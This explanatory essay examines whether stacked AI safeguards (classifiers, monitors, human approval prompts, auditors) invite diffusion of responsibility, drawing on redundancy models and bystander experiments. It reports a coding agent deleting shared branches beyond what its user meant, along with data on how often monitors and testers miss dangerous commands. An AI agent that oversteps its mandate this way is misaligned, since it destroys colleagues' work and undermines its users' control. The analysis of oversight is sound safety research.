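# Diffusion of responsibility among layers of AI oversight

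## The layers of AI oversight and the question about them

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does and stopping or reporting what it should not do. Companies that build and run AI systems rarely rely on a single check. They train the model to refuse some requests, add automated filters and monitors, ask people to approve risky steps and, increasingly, let outside auditors examine the whole arrangement. Each check that could stop or report a problem on its own is a layer, and the layers that one action passes through make up a stack.

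In social psychology, diffusion of responsibility occurs when several people could deal with a problem and each does less because another may act, or ought to. It seems likely to occur in layered AI safeguards too. A user may skim a permission prompt because a classifier has already screened the command, while the engineers who tune the classifier may accept a few more misses because a user will see the prompt. If both reason this way, a command can run without anyone having checked it properly. It is less clear how often this happens, or whether it cancels the benefit of having several layers.

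### One request through the stack

Claude Code is a programming agent made by Anthropic that can run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log of times when the agent did something its user had not wanted. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work within a software project, and some exist only on one developer's machine while others sit on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only local branches.

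The model's own training was the earliest safeguard that could have prevented this. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and resist users who try to trick them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, rates this method as effective but imperfect. The model receives more information than any other layer, including the request, the files it opens and the output of its commands. It can decline or ask what the user meant, but a request to tidy up branches gives it no reason to refuse. Anthropic calls this kind of failure overeagerness, meaning that the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve.

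Other models, called classifiers, work alongside the main model and sort text or actions into acceptable and unacceptable. Claude Code runs a probe over the web pages, files and command output that the agent is about to read. The probe checks for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has planted to hijack the agent, and it can only attach a warning. A list of branch names would not trigger it. Chat products also commonly filter the model's replies for dangerous content, but such a filter would not flag a delete command either.

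The layer best placed to catch the deletion is a monitor that Anthropic calls the transcript classifier. It judges commands before they run and can block them. Routine actions, such as reading files or editing code inside the project, skip it. In the original design, it received only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removed command output because hostile text tends to arrive in it. Anthropic has since added some facts about the state of the project to the classifier's input. By Anthropic's account, the classifier should block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. On 52 real overeager actions from Anthropic staff sessions, the classifier let 17% through.

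The human reviewer is the user, who sees each command in a prompt and can refuse it. Unlike the automated layers, the user knows what the request meant. Human review was the default for individual and team subscribers until August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. This doesn't prove they are careless, since most commands are safe. So Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, which replaced the command in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one partway through each tester's coding session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which probably made them less careful, so I would not apply the 13.6% figure to an engineer guarding a live database. Anthropic was also evaluating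 its own product.

 

People do read some of what they approve. Users in ordinary sessions reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

The deployer is the organisation that puts the model to use, here the user's employer. Its administrators can use settings to choose the permission mode for all staff, tell the classifier which servers to trust, and add rules that no employee's request can override. A rule against deleting shared branches would have stopped this command if someone had written one beforehand.

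Outside auditors are furthest from the event. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that in October 2026 the company began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models and will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with places for METR and three other organisations. One of them was the research group Transluce, whose *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Auditors of this kind, whose main power is to publish, examine tests and records for a whole system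 and would not normally see one team's branches disappear.

Other schemes divide oversight differently. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts checks by the stage of an agent's work: input filters when it takes in information, verification of its plans, permission gates when it acts, anomaly detection when it reviews the outcome, and tamper-evident logs throughout. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) extends the list upwards to staff, management, regulators and government.

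### Why developers stack layers

The usual reason for having several layers of oversight is that no single layer is good enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an initiative that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and notes that attacks on safeguards still succeed fairly often, although less often than before. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out a further drawback of relying on the trained model alone. In most institutions, an important judgment passes through several people who can catch each other's mistakes, but a model that makes every judgment is a single point of failure.

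The standard answer is defence in depth, which the safety report defines as using multiple independent and overlapping layers, so that if one fails, others still work. The report compares this to protection against infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each leave gaps but together cut the risk substantially. It illustrates the layers as a row of Swiss cheese slices, in which a danger gets through only where the holes line up.

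Much depends on whether the layers are independent. Anthropic tried to build some independence into Claude Code by keeping command output from the transcript classifier. An attacker's planted text must first get past the probe and take over the agent, which must then issue a command that looks harmless to a classifier that never received the planted text. Getting past both is harder than getting past either one, more because they receive different inputs than because there are two of them.

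*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) formalizes the same hope. In its example, AI agents decide which lakes a company's factories will pollute. An arrangement has "k-oversight" if at least *k* agents are responsible for each harmful outcome. If two agents are responsible, one can compensate when the other makes an error or goes rogue. In this framework, more responsible agents mean more safety, but the psychology of bystanders suggests that each agent may do less when others share the responsibility. The definition of k-oversight cannot settle this, because it counts responsible agents without considering how hard each one tries.

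### Two questions that people run together

One question is whether each layer becomes less careful because the others exist. Another is whether all the layers together catch less than one careful layer would alone. The answer to either question can be yes while the answer to the other is no.

Adding a second reviewer can improve oversight even if both reviewers become less careful. If one reviewer working alone misses 10% of dangerous commands, and two reviewers each miss 20%, the two together miss only 4%, provided their misses are independent.

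The reverse can happen too, as with the transcript classifier, which has two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, misses 6.6% of the real overeager actions. A slower stage then reconsiders only the commands that the filter flagged, and can release them. The two together miss 17%, but not because anyone relaxed. Anthropic added the slower stage to reduce false alarms, which fell from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary commands. Because this stage can only release commands that the filter has stopped, it can't increase the number of overeager actions caught. So it helps to ask what a layer is able to do before asking about anyone's motivation.

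It also matters whether a layer can become less careful because other layers exist. A classifier with fixed weights and a fixed prompt treats a command the same way whether or not a person also reviews it. The engineers who set its threshold do know about the other layers, so in an automated stack they may well be the ones who become less careful. Language-model agents are a less clear case, since their instructions can mention other reviewers and their behaviour may change in response.

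### Four ways to miss the same deletion

Suppose the log shows that the classifier allowed the delete command, the user approved it and the branches were deleted. At least four mechanisms could have produced that log.

- Diffusion of responsibility: each party does less because it believes another party will act or ought to. The user approves the deletion on the assumption that the classifier would have stopped anything dangerous.
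- Social loafing: lower effort on a shared task than the same person would make alone. Two colleagues review the agent's commands as a pair, only the pair's results count, and each reads faster than either would alone.
- Automation complacency: reduced checking of a machine because it has usually been right. The agent's last fifty commands were harmless, so the user clicks "approve" on the next.
- Correlated failure: layers missing the same problems because they share a weakness, whatever effort each makes. The agent takes "clean up" as permission to delete shared branches, and the classifier, which also runs on a Claude model, makes the same mistake.

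Automation complacency can occur with only one checker, so when there is a second, it is easy to mistake complacency for diffusion of responsibility. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. This drop is consistent with both complacency and tiredness. It is poor evidence for diffusion, because Anthropic describes no comparison group of testers who believed that another check came after theirs.

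The same study offers weak evidence that human and classifier errors are correlated. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, about 5%. They refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. Six is a small number, but this is the pattern to expect if some commands look innocent to both people and the classifier. If both layers had been in place and either could block a command, they would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The classifier's errors may also be correlated with the agent's. In most of the missed real overeager actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but then accepted an earlier remark by the user as consent, which is close to the agent's own error.

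These problems need different remedies. Making one named person answerable might cure diffusion, telling each checker how well it performed might cure loafing, and planting occasional errors might keep a complacent reviewer alert. None of these would do much about a weakness that two layers share. To address that, the second layer needs different training or information from the first.

### Care before a harm and blame after it

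Much writing on AI uses "diffusion of responsibility" in a different sense, to mean the difficulty of holding anyone accountable after harm has occurred. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how accountability is spread across teams, and across a system's provider, deployer and user, until no single actor is answerable. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) finds a "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains, where each company can plausibly blame another. An older name for this is the problem of many hands, a term *The Conscience Fallacy* takes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum.

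*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that developers lose some of their reason for caution when they expect no one to go to prison for a system's decisions and work in companies that authorities struggle to fine. This is a plausible prediction about incentives, not a measurement of how careful developers are.

Clear blame and careful oversight can also occur without each other. In the branch case, blame is easy to assign because the log records that the user clicked "approve", but the user may have seen one line of text after fifty harmless ones. Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" covers the more extreme situation, in which a human operator is blamed for a failure despite having had little control over the automated system. Conversely, every layer might do its job well and still leave a harm that nobody can trace to a culprit. In *Anticipatory Human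 Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the person in charge of an agent a duty to set its limits before it acts, and a separate obligation to answer for the result afterwards, regardless of fault. Diffusion of responsibility in the psychologist's sense concerns the earlier duty, which is whether people and models take care while they can still prevent harm.

Evidence on this question comes from several fields. Mathematical models can calculate the miss rate of a stack of layers from the effort of each layer and the overlap between them, but both inputs are unknown. Experiments on bystanders and on pairs of checkers can isolate the effect of another person's presence, though the volunteers usually have little at stake. Experiments on AI agents are easy to repeat, but a new model or a reworded prompt may change the result. Tests of stacked safeguards count misses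 without measuring how much care went into each check. Observers in hospitals and software teams watch people whose mistakes matter, but they rarely learn what one careful checker would have caught alone. Child protection inquiries examine cases in which police, doctors, schools and social workers all had some duty towards the same child, and can trace in detail how each left the others to deal with a danger. Like incident reports and court records about AI systems, these inquiries start from failures, so they mostly omit cases that a second layer caught in time.

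## What mathematical models of redundancy predict

### Layers with fixed miss rates

The simplest model gives each layer of oversight a fixed miss rate. If any one layer can stop a problem, the problem gets through only when every layer misses it. If the misses are independent, the probability of that is the product of the layers' miss rates. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* includes an example from Jonathan Bendor, who wrote on redundancy in government. A car has two separate braking circuits, each of which fails one time in ten. Both fail one time in a hundred, and adding a third circuit cuts the chance of total brake failure to one in a thousand.

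The same arithmetic applies to people who review an AI agent's commands. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, one reviewer with a 10% miss rate lets through 100, and two such reviewers together let through 10. If both become less careful and miss 20% each, as in the earlier example, they let through 40, four times as many.

A second reviewer stops helping when the two miss rates multiply to 10%, the miss rate of one careful reviewer. If both reviewers miss the same share of dangerous commands, this happens when each misses about 32% (the square root of 0.1), and so catches 68% instead of 90%. With more layers, each reviewer can miss more before the benefit disappears. Three layers match the single careful reviewer when each misses 46%, and five when each misses 63%. Miss rates can also rise by a larger factor if the careful reviewer misses less to begin with. If one careful reviewer misses only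 1%, two reviewers do no better than one when each misses 10%, which is ten times as many.

So if misses are independent, it takes a lot of slacking to cancel the benefit of a second layer.

### Misses that overlap

Without independence, the second layer's overall miss rate is the wrong number to multiply by. The right one is its miss rate on the cases that the first layer has already missed:

stack's miss rate = (first layer's miss rate) × (second layer's miss rate on what the first missed)

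If the first reviewer misses 10% of errors and the second misses half of those, the pair misses 5%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. If both reviewers become less careful and each miss 20%, and the second still misses half of what the first missed, the pair misses 10%, the same as one careful reviewer. Doubling the miss rate therefore cancels the benefit of the second reviewer. With independent misses, the rate would have to more than triple.

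A small shared weakness is enough to produce a figure like one half. Suppose 5% of dangerous commands look innocent to every reviewer, and each reviewer misses about 5% of the rest at random, for a total miss rate of 10%. Two reviewers together would then miss 5.3%, and three would miss 5.01%. A hundred would still miss 5%, because adding reviewers reduces only the random misses.

Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands shows a slight overlap of this kind. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, about 9.5% of the commands would have got past both, but 10.4% did. The gap is small mainly because the testers caught so few of the commands.

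A second layer can have a high miss rate on the cases the first layer let through because the two layers share a blind spot, because those cases are harder, or because the second reviewer is less careful when someone has already checked. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to give the second reviewer the same cases without any hint that they had been checked before. This is easy with two AI classifiers that have fixed instructions.

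### The volunteer's dilemma

In the multiplication rule, the modeller sets each layer's effort, whereas in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) the players choose whether to act. Several people notice a hazard that any one of them can deal with at a personal cost *c*. If at least one person acts, everyone gains a benefit *b*, which is larger than *c*; otherwise nobody gains anything. A person alone would always act, but in a group each would rather someone else did. Diekmann connected the game with the diffusion of responsibility that the psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968.

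No choice is best regardless of what the others do. Acting is better if everyone else will hold back, and holding back is better if someone else will act. When all *n* people are in the same position and can't coordinate, the standard solution is an equilibrium in which each abstains with the same probability *q*. People will only leave the choice to chance if acting and abstaining pay equally well on average:

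b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

On the left is the payoff from acting. On the right is the payoff from abstaining, which is *b* times the chance that at least one of the other *n* − 1 people acts. Solving for *q* gives

q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

and the chance that all *n* people abstain is

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If acting costs a tenth of the benefit, two people each abstain 10% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is 1%. With five people, each abstains 56% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is 5.6%. That chance approaches 10% as the group grows.

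The rise occurs even though a larger group has more people who might act. In equilibrium, the chance that all the others abstain must equal *c/b* for each person, here 10%, whatever the size of the group. If it were higher, that person would do better by acting, and if it were lower, by abstaining. The hazard goes unaddressed when that person abstains too, which is more likely in a larger group. Everyone's expected payoff is *b* − *c*, the same as from acting for certain, so nobody gains from having others in the group.

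The game has other equilibria, in which one person always acts and the rest never do. These avoid the problem completely, but the players need some way to settle who that person is. Diekmann concluded that there is a definite answer to what a rational player should do only if the players can communicate freely. A duty rota would also settle who acts.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that individuals volunteer less often in larger groups, as the equilibrium predicts. But laboratory experiments have generally not confirmed the more alarming prediction that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer at all.

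One reason may be that some people like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, told students in groups of two to eight that one member had missed out on a ten-dollar bonus, and that any other member could give up one or four dollars to help. Between 15% and 36% volunteered as soon as they could, depending on the cost and on whether the group would learn who had paid. People like this nearly guarantee that somebody acts in a crowd, but they'd be less help in a stack of three or four layers. If 22% of people always act, as in the anonymous one-dollar version of the experiment, and the other players know this, then in Diekmann's game with *c/b* at 0.1 the others would volunteer less often, by just enough to cancel out the effect of the eager ones in any group of up to ten.

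### Why the two models disagree

The multiplication rule predicts that adding layers helps, while the volunteer's dilemma predicts that adding people makes things worse. The predictions differ because failures have different causes in the two models. Under the multiplication rule, each person tries equally hard no matter who else is checking, and problems get through because detection is imperfect. In the volunteer's dilemma, anyone who acts succeeds, so problems get through only when nobody acts. One person alone never fails in that game, so adding people can't improve the result.

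A user looking at a permission prompt chooses how hard to look, and may look hard and still miss the danger. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) combines the choice of effort and the chance of a miss in a short model. Each member of a team checks a system independently and chooses a miss rate, *m*. A lower miss rate takes more effort. If an error gets past everyone, each member suffers the same penalty.

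Cheng proved that each member's miss rate rises as the team grows. The effect on the whole team's miss rate depends on how quickly further vigilance gets easier as a checker relaxes. If a 1% rise in a checker's miss rate cuts the effort needed for further vigilance by more than 1%, checkers stop relaxing fairly soon and a larger team catches more. If the cut is smaller than 1%, they relax so far that a larger team catches less. Economists call the ratio of these two percentage changes an elasticity, so the threshold is an elasticity of 1.

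The table solves Cheng's equation for cost curves whose elasticity is constant. In every row, a checker working alone would miss 10%.

| Elasticity | Two checkers: each misses | Two checkers: both miss | Five checkers: all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort fixed | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 22% | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 32% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 22% | 28% |

With an elasticity of 1, halving the miss rate from 40% to 20% takes the same effort as halving it from 2% to 1%. Two checkers then relax until each misses 32%, which is exactly the break-even point, and adding more checkers doesn't change the combined miss rate. The volunteer's dilemma is the extreme case, with an elasticity of zero.

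For people reading commands, the second row seems more realistic to me than the fourth. Skimming a prompt probably catches the crude dangers with little effort, while cutting the miss rate from 2% to 1% could take a lot of work. That would favour more layers. But Cheng offers no data on the shape of the curve, and the result also depends on every checker suffering the same penalty, which is rarely true of a user, a deployer and an outside auditor.

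### Who does the work when stakes differ

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* considers parties who have different amounts to lose and different costs of effort. It uses walls around a city to illustrate three cases. If the defence depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' total effort matters. If attackers will come over at the lowest point, the lowest effort by any builder matters (the "weakest link" case). If there are several walls and only the highest counts, the greatest effort by any builder matters (the "best shot" case).

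Varian found that when total effort counts, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. The same happens in the best-shot case. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least motivated party, so everyone matches that party's effort.

A stack of independent layers resembles the total-effort case if each extra unit of effort cuts a layer's miss rate by the same proportion. That is the elasticity of 1 in the table, and it is consistent with Varian's result that identical parties put in the same total effort however many there are. Anthropic's two-stage transcript classifier is closer to a weakest link, because a block stands only if both stages uphold it. If a company adds parties who differ in how hard they find the work, reliability rises in the total-effort case, because a bigger group is more likely to include someone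 who finds the work easy, but falls in the weakest-link case, because the group is also more likely to include someone who finds it hard.

Varian also looked at what happens when one party moves first and the other can see what it did, much as an AI developer releases a model before a deployer decides what filters to add. In the total-effort case, moving in turn never produces more reliability than moving at the same time, and sometimes produces less. If the developer has somewhat more to lose than the deployer, it can still do very little, knowing that the deployer will have to step in, and the deployer will do less than the developer would have. To get the most reliability, the party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost should go first, because it will do nothing and the better-motivated party will then do the job properly.

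For the total-effort case, Varian proposes making the party that can prevent failure at the lowest cost liable for everyone else's losses, so that it weighs the whole harm against its own effort. This is an economic argument for risk ownership, but the remedy requires a court or regulator to know whose costs are lowest. The remedy also fails in the weakest-link case, where every party's effort is necessary, so Varian instead recommends a standard of due care there, with liability for any party that falls below it.

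### Sagan's case against more guards

In all of these models, the worst an extra layer can do is make the others less careful. Sagan (2004), a political scientist writing about nuclear security, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that an extra layer can also do damage of its own. According to Stanford's summary of the paper, the United States had rushed more guards to its nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 2001, and experts were urging Congress to add still more. Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards might backfire.

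Adding redundant parts can make a system less safe because of common-mode errors, in which a fault in one component disables all the others. In a passage that Farnam Street reprints, Sagan imagines a plane on which 40% of engine failures cause a fire or explosion that brings it down. If each engine fails once in 1,000 flights, a plane with one engine crashes once in 1,000 flights. With two engines, the rate falls to about 0.8 per 1,000, because the second engine usually keeps the plane flying but can also destroy it. With three, it rises to 1.2 per 1,000, which is worse than with one. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it put two engines on the 777.

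Adding a second reviewer with the same blind spot as the first doesn't change the miss rate, but a common-mode error makes things worse than before. Among guards, the equivalent is an insider working for the attackers, and every new recruit might be one. In AI oversight, it might be a monitor that has powerful credentials and that an attacker could hijack.

The danger can be hard to foresee. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells a case from one of Sagan's books. The US Air Force kept a B-52 circling over its early-warning radar at Thule so that, if the radar went silent, someone could check whether an attack had destroyed it. The bomber crashed about seven miles away. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have taken the silence for a Soviet attack.

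Sagan's next reason is social shirking, another name for diffusion of responsibility. Sagan argued that engineers tend to overlook it because people in an organisation, unlike spare parts in a machine, know they have backup. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft, and Norman suspects that the fault survived partly because there were so many reviewers. That's possible, but the crash is weak evidence for shirking. Even if each reviewer independently had a 90% chance of missing such a fault, all 100 would miss it only about once in 38,000 times. More likely, most of them never examined the switches, or all worked from the same misleading information.

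Sagan's last reason is overcompensation, meaning that people take bigger risks because they feel protected. Sagan applied this to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after two rubber seals failed in unusually cold weather. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster had supported a delay. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that a second seal backed up the first, but the cold had weakened both seals. The official inquiry instead stressed pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed rules and habits that had gradually made the danger seem normal.

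Overcompensation is easy to miss when counting errors. A company might give a coding agent access to its live database because a classifier now checks every command. Even if the classifier remains as accurate and the user as careful as before, the expected damage could go up.

### Bunn's reply and the shape of the curve

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect each other's performance but questioned Sagan's numbers. To illustrate shirking, Sagan had assumed that one guard is 75% effective and that each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 60% effective each, three are 45% effective, and six are 0% effective. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each guard added. The table gives the chance that the whole force fails, which happens only if every guard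 fails.

| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points each time | Bunn: times 0.85 each time | Bunn: times 0.95 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 16% | 13% | 8% |
| 3 | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| 4 | 24% | 8% | 2% |
| 5 | 44% | 8% | 1% |
| 6 | 100% | 9% | 0.5% |

Even under Sagan's assumption, two guards are better than one, and a force does clearly worse than a single guard only once it reaches five. Bunn thought multiplication more plausible because experienced people around the world protect facilities with large guard forces and evidently don't believe that each guard becomes useless after the first few, though this shows only what those people believe. The 0.85 curve also eventually falls, and a force of fourteen does slightly worse than a single guard.

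Extra guards might also make each other more effective. Guards at some US nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might stay and fight. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task, and a single traitor matters less among twenty guards than among five. But Bunn also warned, as Sagan had not, that plants that add guards quickly may overwork their existing ones, lower their hiring standards or cut training.

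Bunn's main objection was that there were no public data on how strong any of these effects are. Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear facilities already run, but warned that guards who know they are being tested will probably shirk less than usual. In a talk transcribed by Stanford's centre for international security (CISAC, 2017), Sagan recalled that the exchange had made both of them realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

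### Simulating the guards

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tried to test Sagan's argument by computer simulation. Managers in the simulation hire guards whenever security seems too low, but take some months to notice a change. The results supported two of the three mechanisms, common-mode error and shirking, but only common-mode error made security worse by itself. Shirking mainly wasted guards and made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation did not make security worse either, but it led managers to keep opening risky facilities until the system had little margin of safety left.

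Ghaffarzadegan's conference version of *How a System Backfires* gives the model's equations. The simulation starts with eight guards at sites that need ten. In the common-mode runs, managers can properly supervise only ten guards. As the force grows beyond that, infiltrators get in more easily and strengthen the attackers, so the managers hire more guards. When Ghaffarzadegan let supervision grow along with the guard force, security stayed close to its target.

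In the shirking runs, each guard is fully effective until the force reaches ten, 70% effective at twelve, 60% at fifteen and 55% at twenty or more. Twelve guards therefore do the work of 8.4, less than ten guards did. But effectiveness never drops below 55%, so managers who keep hiring get back to the target with about eighteen guards. Ghaffarzadegan notes that other curves give the same overall pattern as long as effectiveness levels off above zero. The finding that shirking alone doesn't backfire therefore depends on that assumption. Sagan's curve drops to zero, so no amount of hiring would get security back to the target.

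The simulation is useful for working out what follows from a given amount of shirking, but finding out how much shirking there is takes experiments on people. In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, for example, Conte and Jacobs (1997) had volunteers check for errors as part of a redundant system.

### Giving one agent the final say

An obvious way to avoid shared responsibility is to give one person or system authority over each decision. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, worked out when this is the only way. They count an agent as responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. They call responsibility diffused when at least two agents are responsible for the same outcome.

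In the main example, the U.S. Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The president could have saved the bill by signing it, and Congress could have saved it by overriding the veto, so both are responsible for its failure.

Naumov and Tao proved that with two agents, the only way to rule out diffusion is to make one of them a dictator, who can bring about any possible outcome whatever the other does. With three or more, the procedure must be what they call an elected dictatorship, in which, however events unfold, a single agent gains that power at some point. In their example, a colonial assembly can send a bill to the governor or the king. The governor can return it to the assembly for a final vote or pass it to the king, and whoever receives it last decides alone.

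The proof covers only agents who act in turn and know everything that earlier agents did. Naumov and Tao point out that a majority vote by paper ballot, where agents choose simultaneously, can avoid both diffusion and dictatorship. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) found no efficient general procedure for checking whether a set of rules allows diffusion, even when every agent acts just once and in a fixed order.

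Under this definition, both the classifier and the user are responsible for the branch deletion in Claude Code, because the classifier could have blocked the command and the user could have refused it. In any stack where two layers could each have stopped the harm, both are responsible. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* counts this redundancy as a protection, while Naumov and Tao treat it as a defect.

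Wrongly blocking a *safe* command creates the opposite problem. Jiang and Naumov discuss a prisoner who escapes execution only if a clemency board and then the governor both agree. If the board refuses, neither is responsible by this definition, because the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency and the governor never had the chance to grant it. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap. Similarly, if a classifier blocks a command that the user needed, neither layer could have guaranteed that it would run. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that, for the procedures it covers, avoiding such gaps also requires an elected dictatorship.

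Naumov and Tao mention that diffusion might lead to a bystander effect, but their mathematics doesn't include reviewers' effort. Two reviewers who read every line of every command still produce diffusion by their definition, while a single reviewer with full authority produces none, however inattentive. Putting one party in charge works perfectly in the volunteer's dilemma, where whoever acts is certain to succeed. When detection is imperfect, it removes the second review, so if the remaining reviewer misses 10% of dangerous commands, that 10% still goes uncaught.

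A deployer could instead let either of two reviewers block a command and name one of them as answerable for the result. That would still be diffusion in Naumov and Tao's terms, because the other reviewer could have prevented the harm.

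## Experiments and field studies on bystanders

Sagan and Bunn had to guess how much less each guard does when other guards are on duty. Psychologists have measured something similar since the 1960s by staging emergencies and varying how many people seem to know about them. Their best-known finding, the bystander effect, is that a person is less likely to help when other people could help too.

The research began after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The New York Times reported that 38 neighbours saw the attack, which lasted more than half an hour, and that none called the police. Later researchers have questioned that account, and at least one neighbour apparently shouted at the attacker. But the story led the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané to ask whether the neighbours held back because there were so many of them, rather than because city life had made them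 callous.

### The seizure experiment

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) recruited 72 students at New York University, most of them women. An assistant put each student alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone. Over the intercom, the experimenter said the students would discuss the personal problems of college life, and that they were in separate rooms to spare them embarrassment. He said he would not be listening. Each student's microphone would be on for about two minutes at a time, while the others were off.

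The other voices were recordings. The first was of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures, particularly when studying hard. The other recorded voices followed, and the real participant spoke last. On his second turn, the young man started calmly, then grew louder and less coherent, asked for help, choked and said he was going to die. After 125 seconds his microphone cut out.

In Darley and Latané's experiment, some participants believed that they alone could hear another student having a seizure. Others had heard one or four more voices in the discussion, so they believed that one or four other people were also listening. The assistant was sitting at the end of the corridor, and Darley and Latané timed how long each participant took to leave the room. They ended the experiment after six minutes.

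Of the participants who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. The average response times were 52, 93 and 166 seconds, respectively. Everyone in the first group eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of the third group, and nobody who had waited three minutes ever reported it. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 people), and the difference in speed between the first two was not statistically significant.

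The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that these students were still undecided about helping, torn between guilt at doing nothing and fear of making fools of themselves. Participants also said afterwards that the other listeners had not affected what they did, although the number of listeners plainly had. Asking AI reviewers whether they rely on each other may therefore not reveal whether they do.

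In one variation, the other listener said he was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital's emergency wards. Participants still went for help as fast as anyone else. Only five people took part in this version, so it is weak evidence about whether reviewers defer to a more expert colleague.

### Three reasons to hold back

The Association for Psychological Science's *How Reflex Responses and Personality Play into the Bystander Effect* defines the three processes by which psychologists traditionally explain the bystander effect: diffusion of responsibility, pluralistic ignorance, and evaluation apprehension. Pluralistic ignorance means taking other people's inaction as a sign that there is no emergency. Evaluation apprehension is the fear that others will judge you badly for how you help.

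The intercom ruled out pluralistic ignorance, because nobody could tell how the other listeners were reacting. Participants were also anonymous and out of sight, so they had less reason to fear the others' judgment. In a 1981 review, Latané and Steve Nida argued that only diffusion of responsibility operates when bystanders are separated like this.

A participant who doesn't help may feel less obliged to, or may feel fully obliged but hope that someone else will help first. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) reports an experiment designed to separate these two possibilities. Participants in Copenhagen used computers, and a "victim" started with 20 points, worth real money, and lost one every second. Any bystander in the victim's group could stop the loss by paying 4 of their own 24 points. Everyone knew exactly what the victim was losing, so nobody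 could misread the situation or raise a false alarm. Each bystander chose in advance how many seconds to wait before helping if nobody else had.

When alone, 61% of people helped at once, compared with 18% with one other bystander and 11% with three. Most of those who no longer helped at once were still willing to help after a delay, so the share who would never help rose only from 25% to 35%. Campos-Mercade concluded that bystanders were mainly hoping someone else would help, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

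### Why danger weakens the effect

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from research between the 1960s and 2010, with over 7,700 participants. The overall effect was g = −0.35, so people with others present scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on helping than people alone. If half of people would help when alone, an effect of this size means that about 35% would help with others present, a much smaller drop than in the seizure experiment.

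The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous, when an attacker was present or when the risk of helping was physical. Fischer and colleagues explain this with the arousal-cost-reward model. People recognise a dangerous emergency faster and are surer it is real, so they become more aroused and more likely to help. Other bystanders can also provide physical help. The effect was also weaker when the other bystanders were all men, were not strangers, or were ordinary participants instead of actors told to do nothing. Experiments that use such actors may therefore exaggerate the effect among real bystanders.

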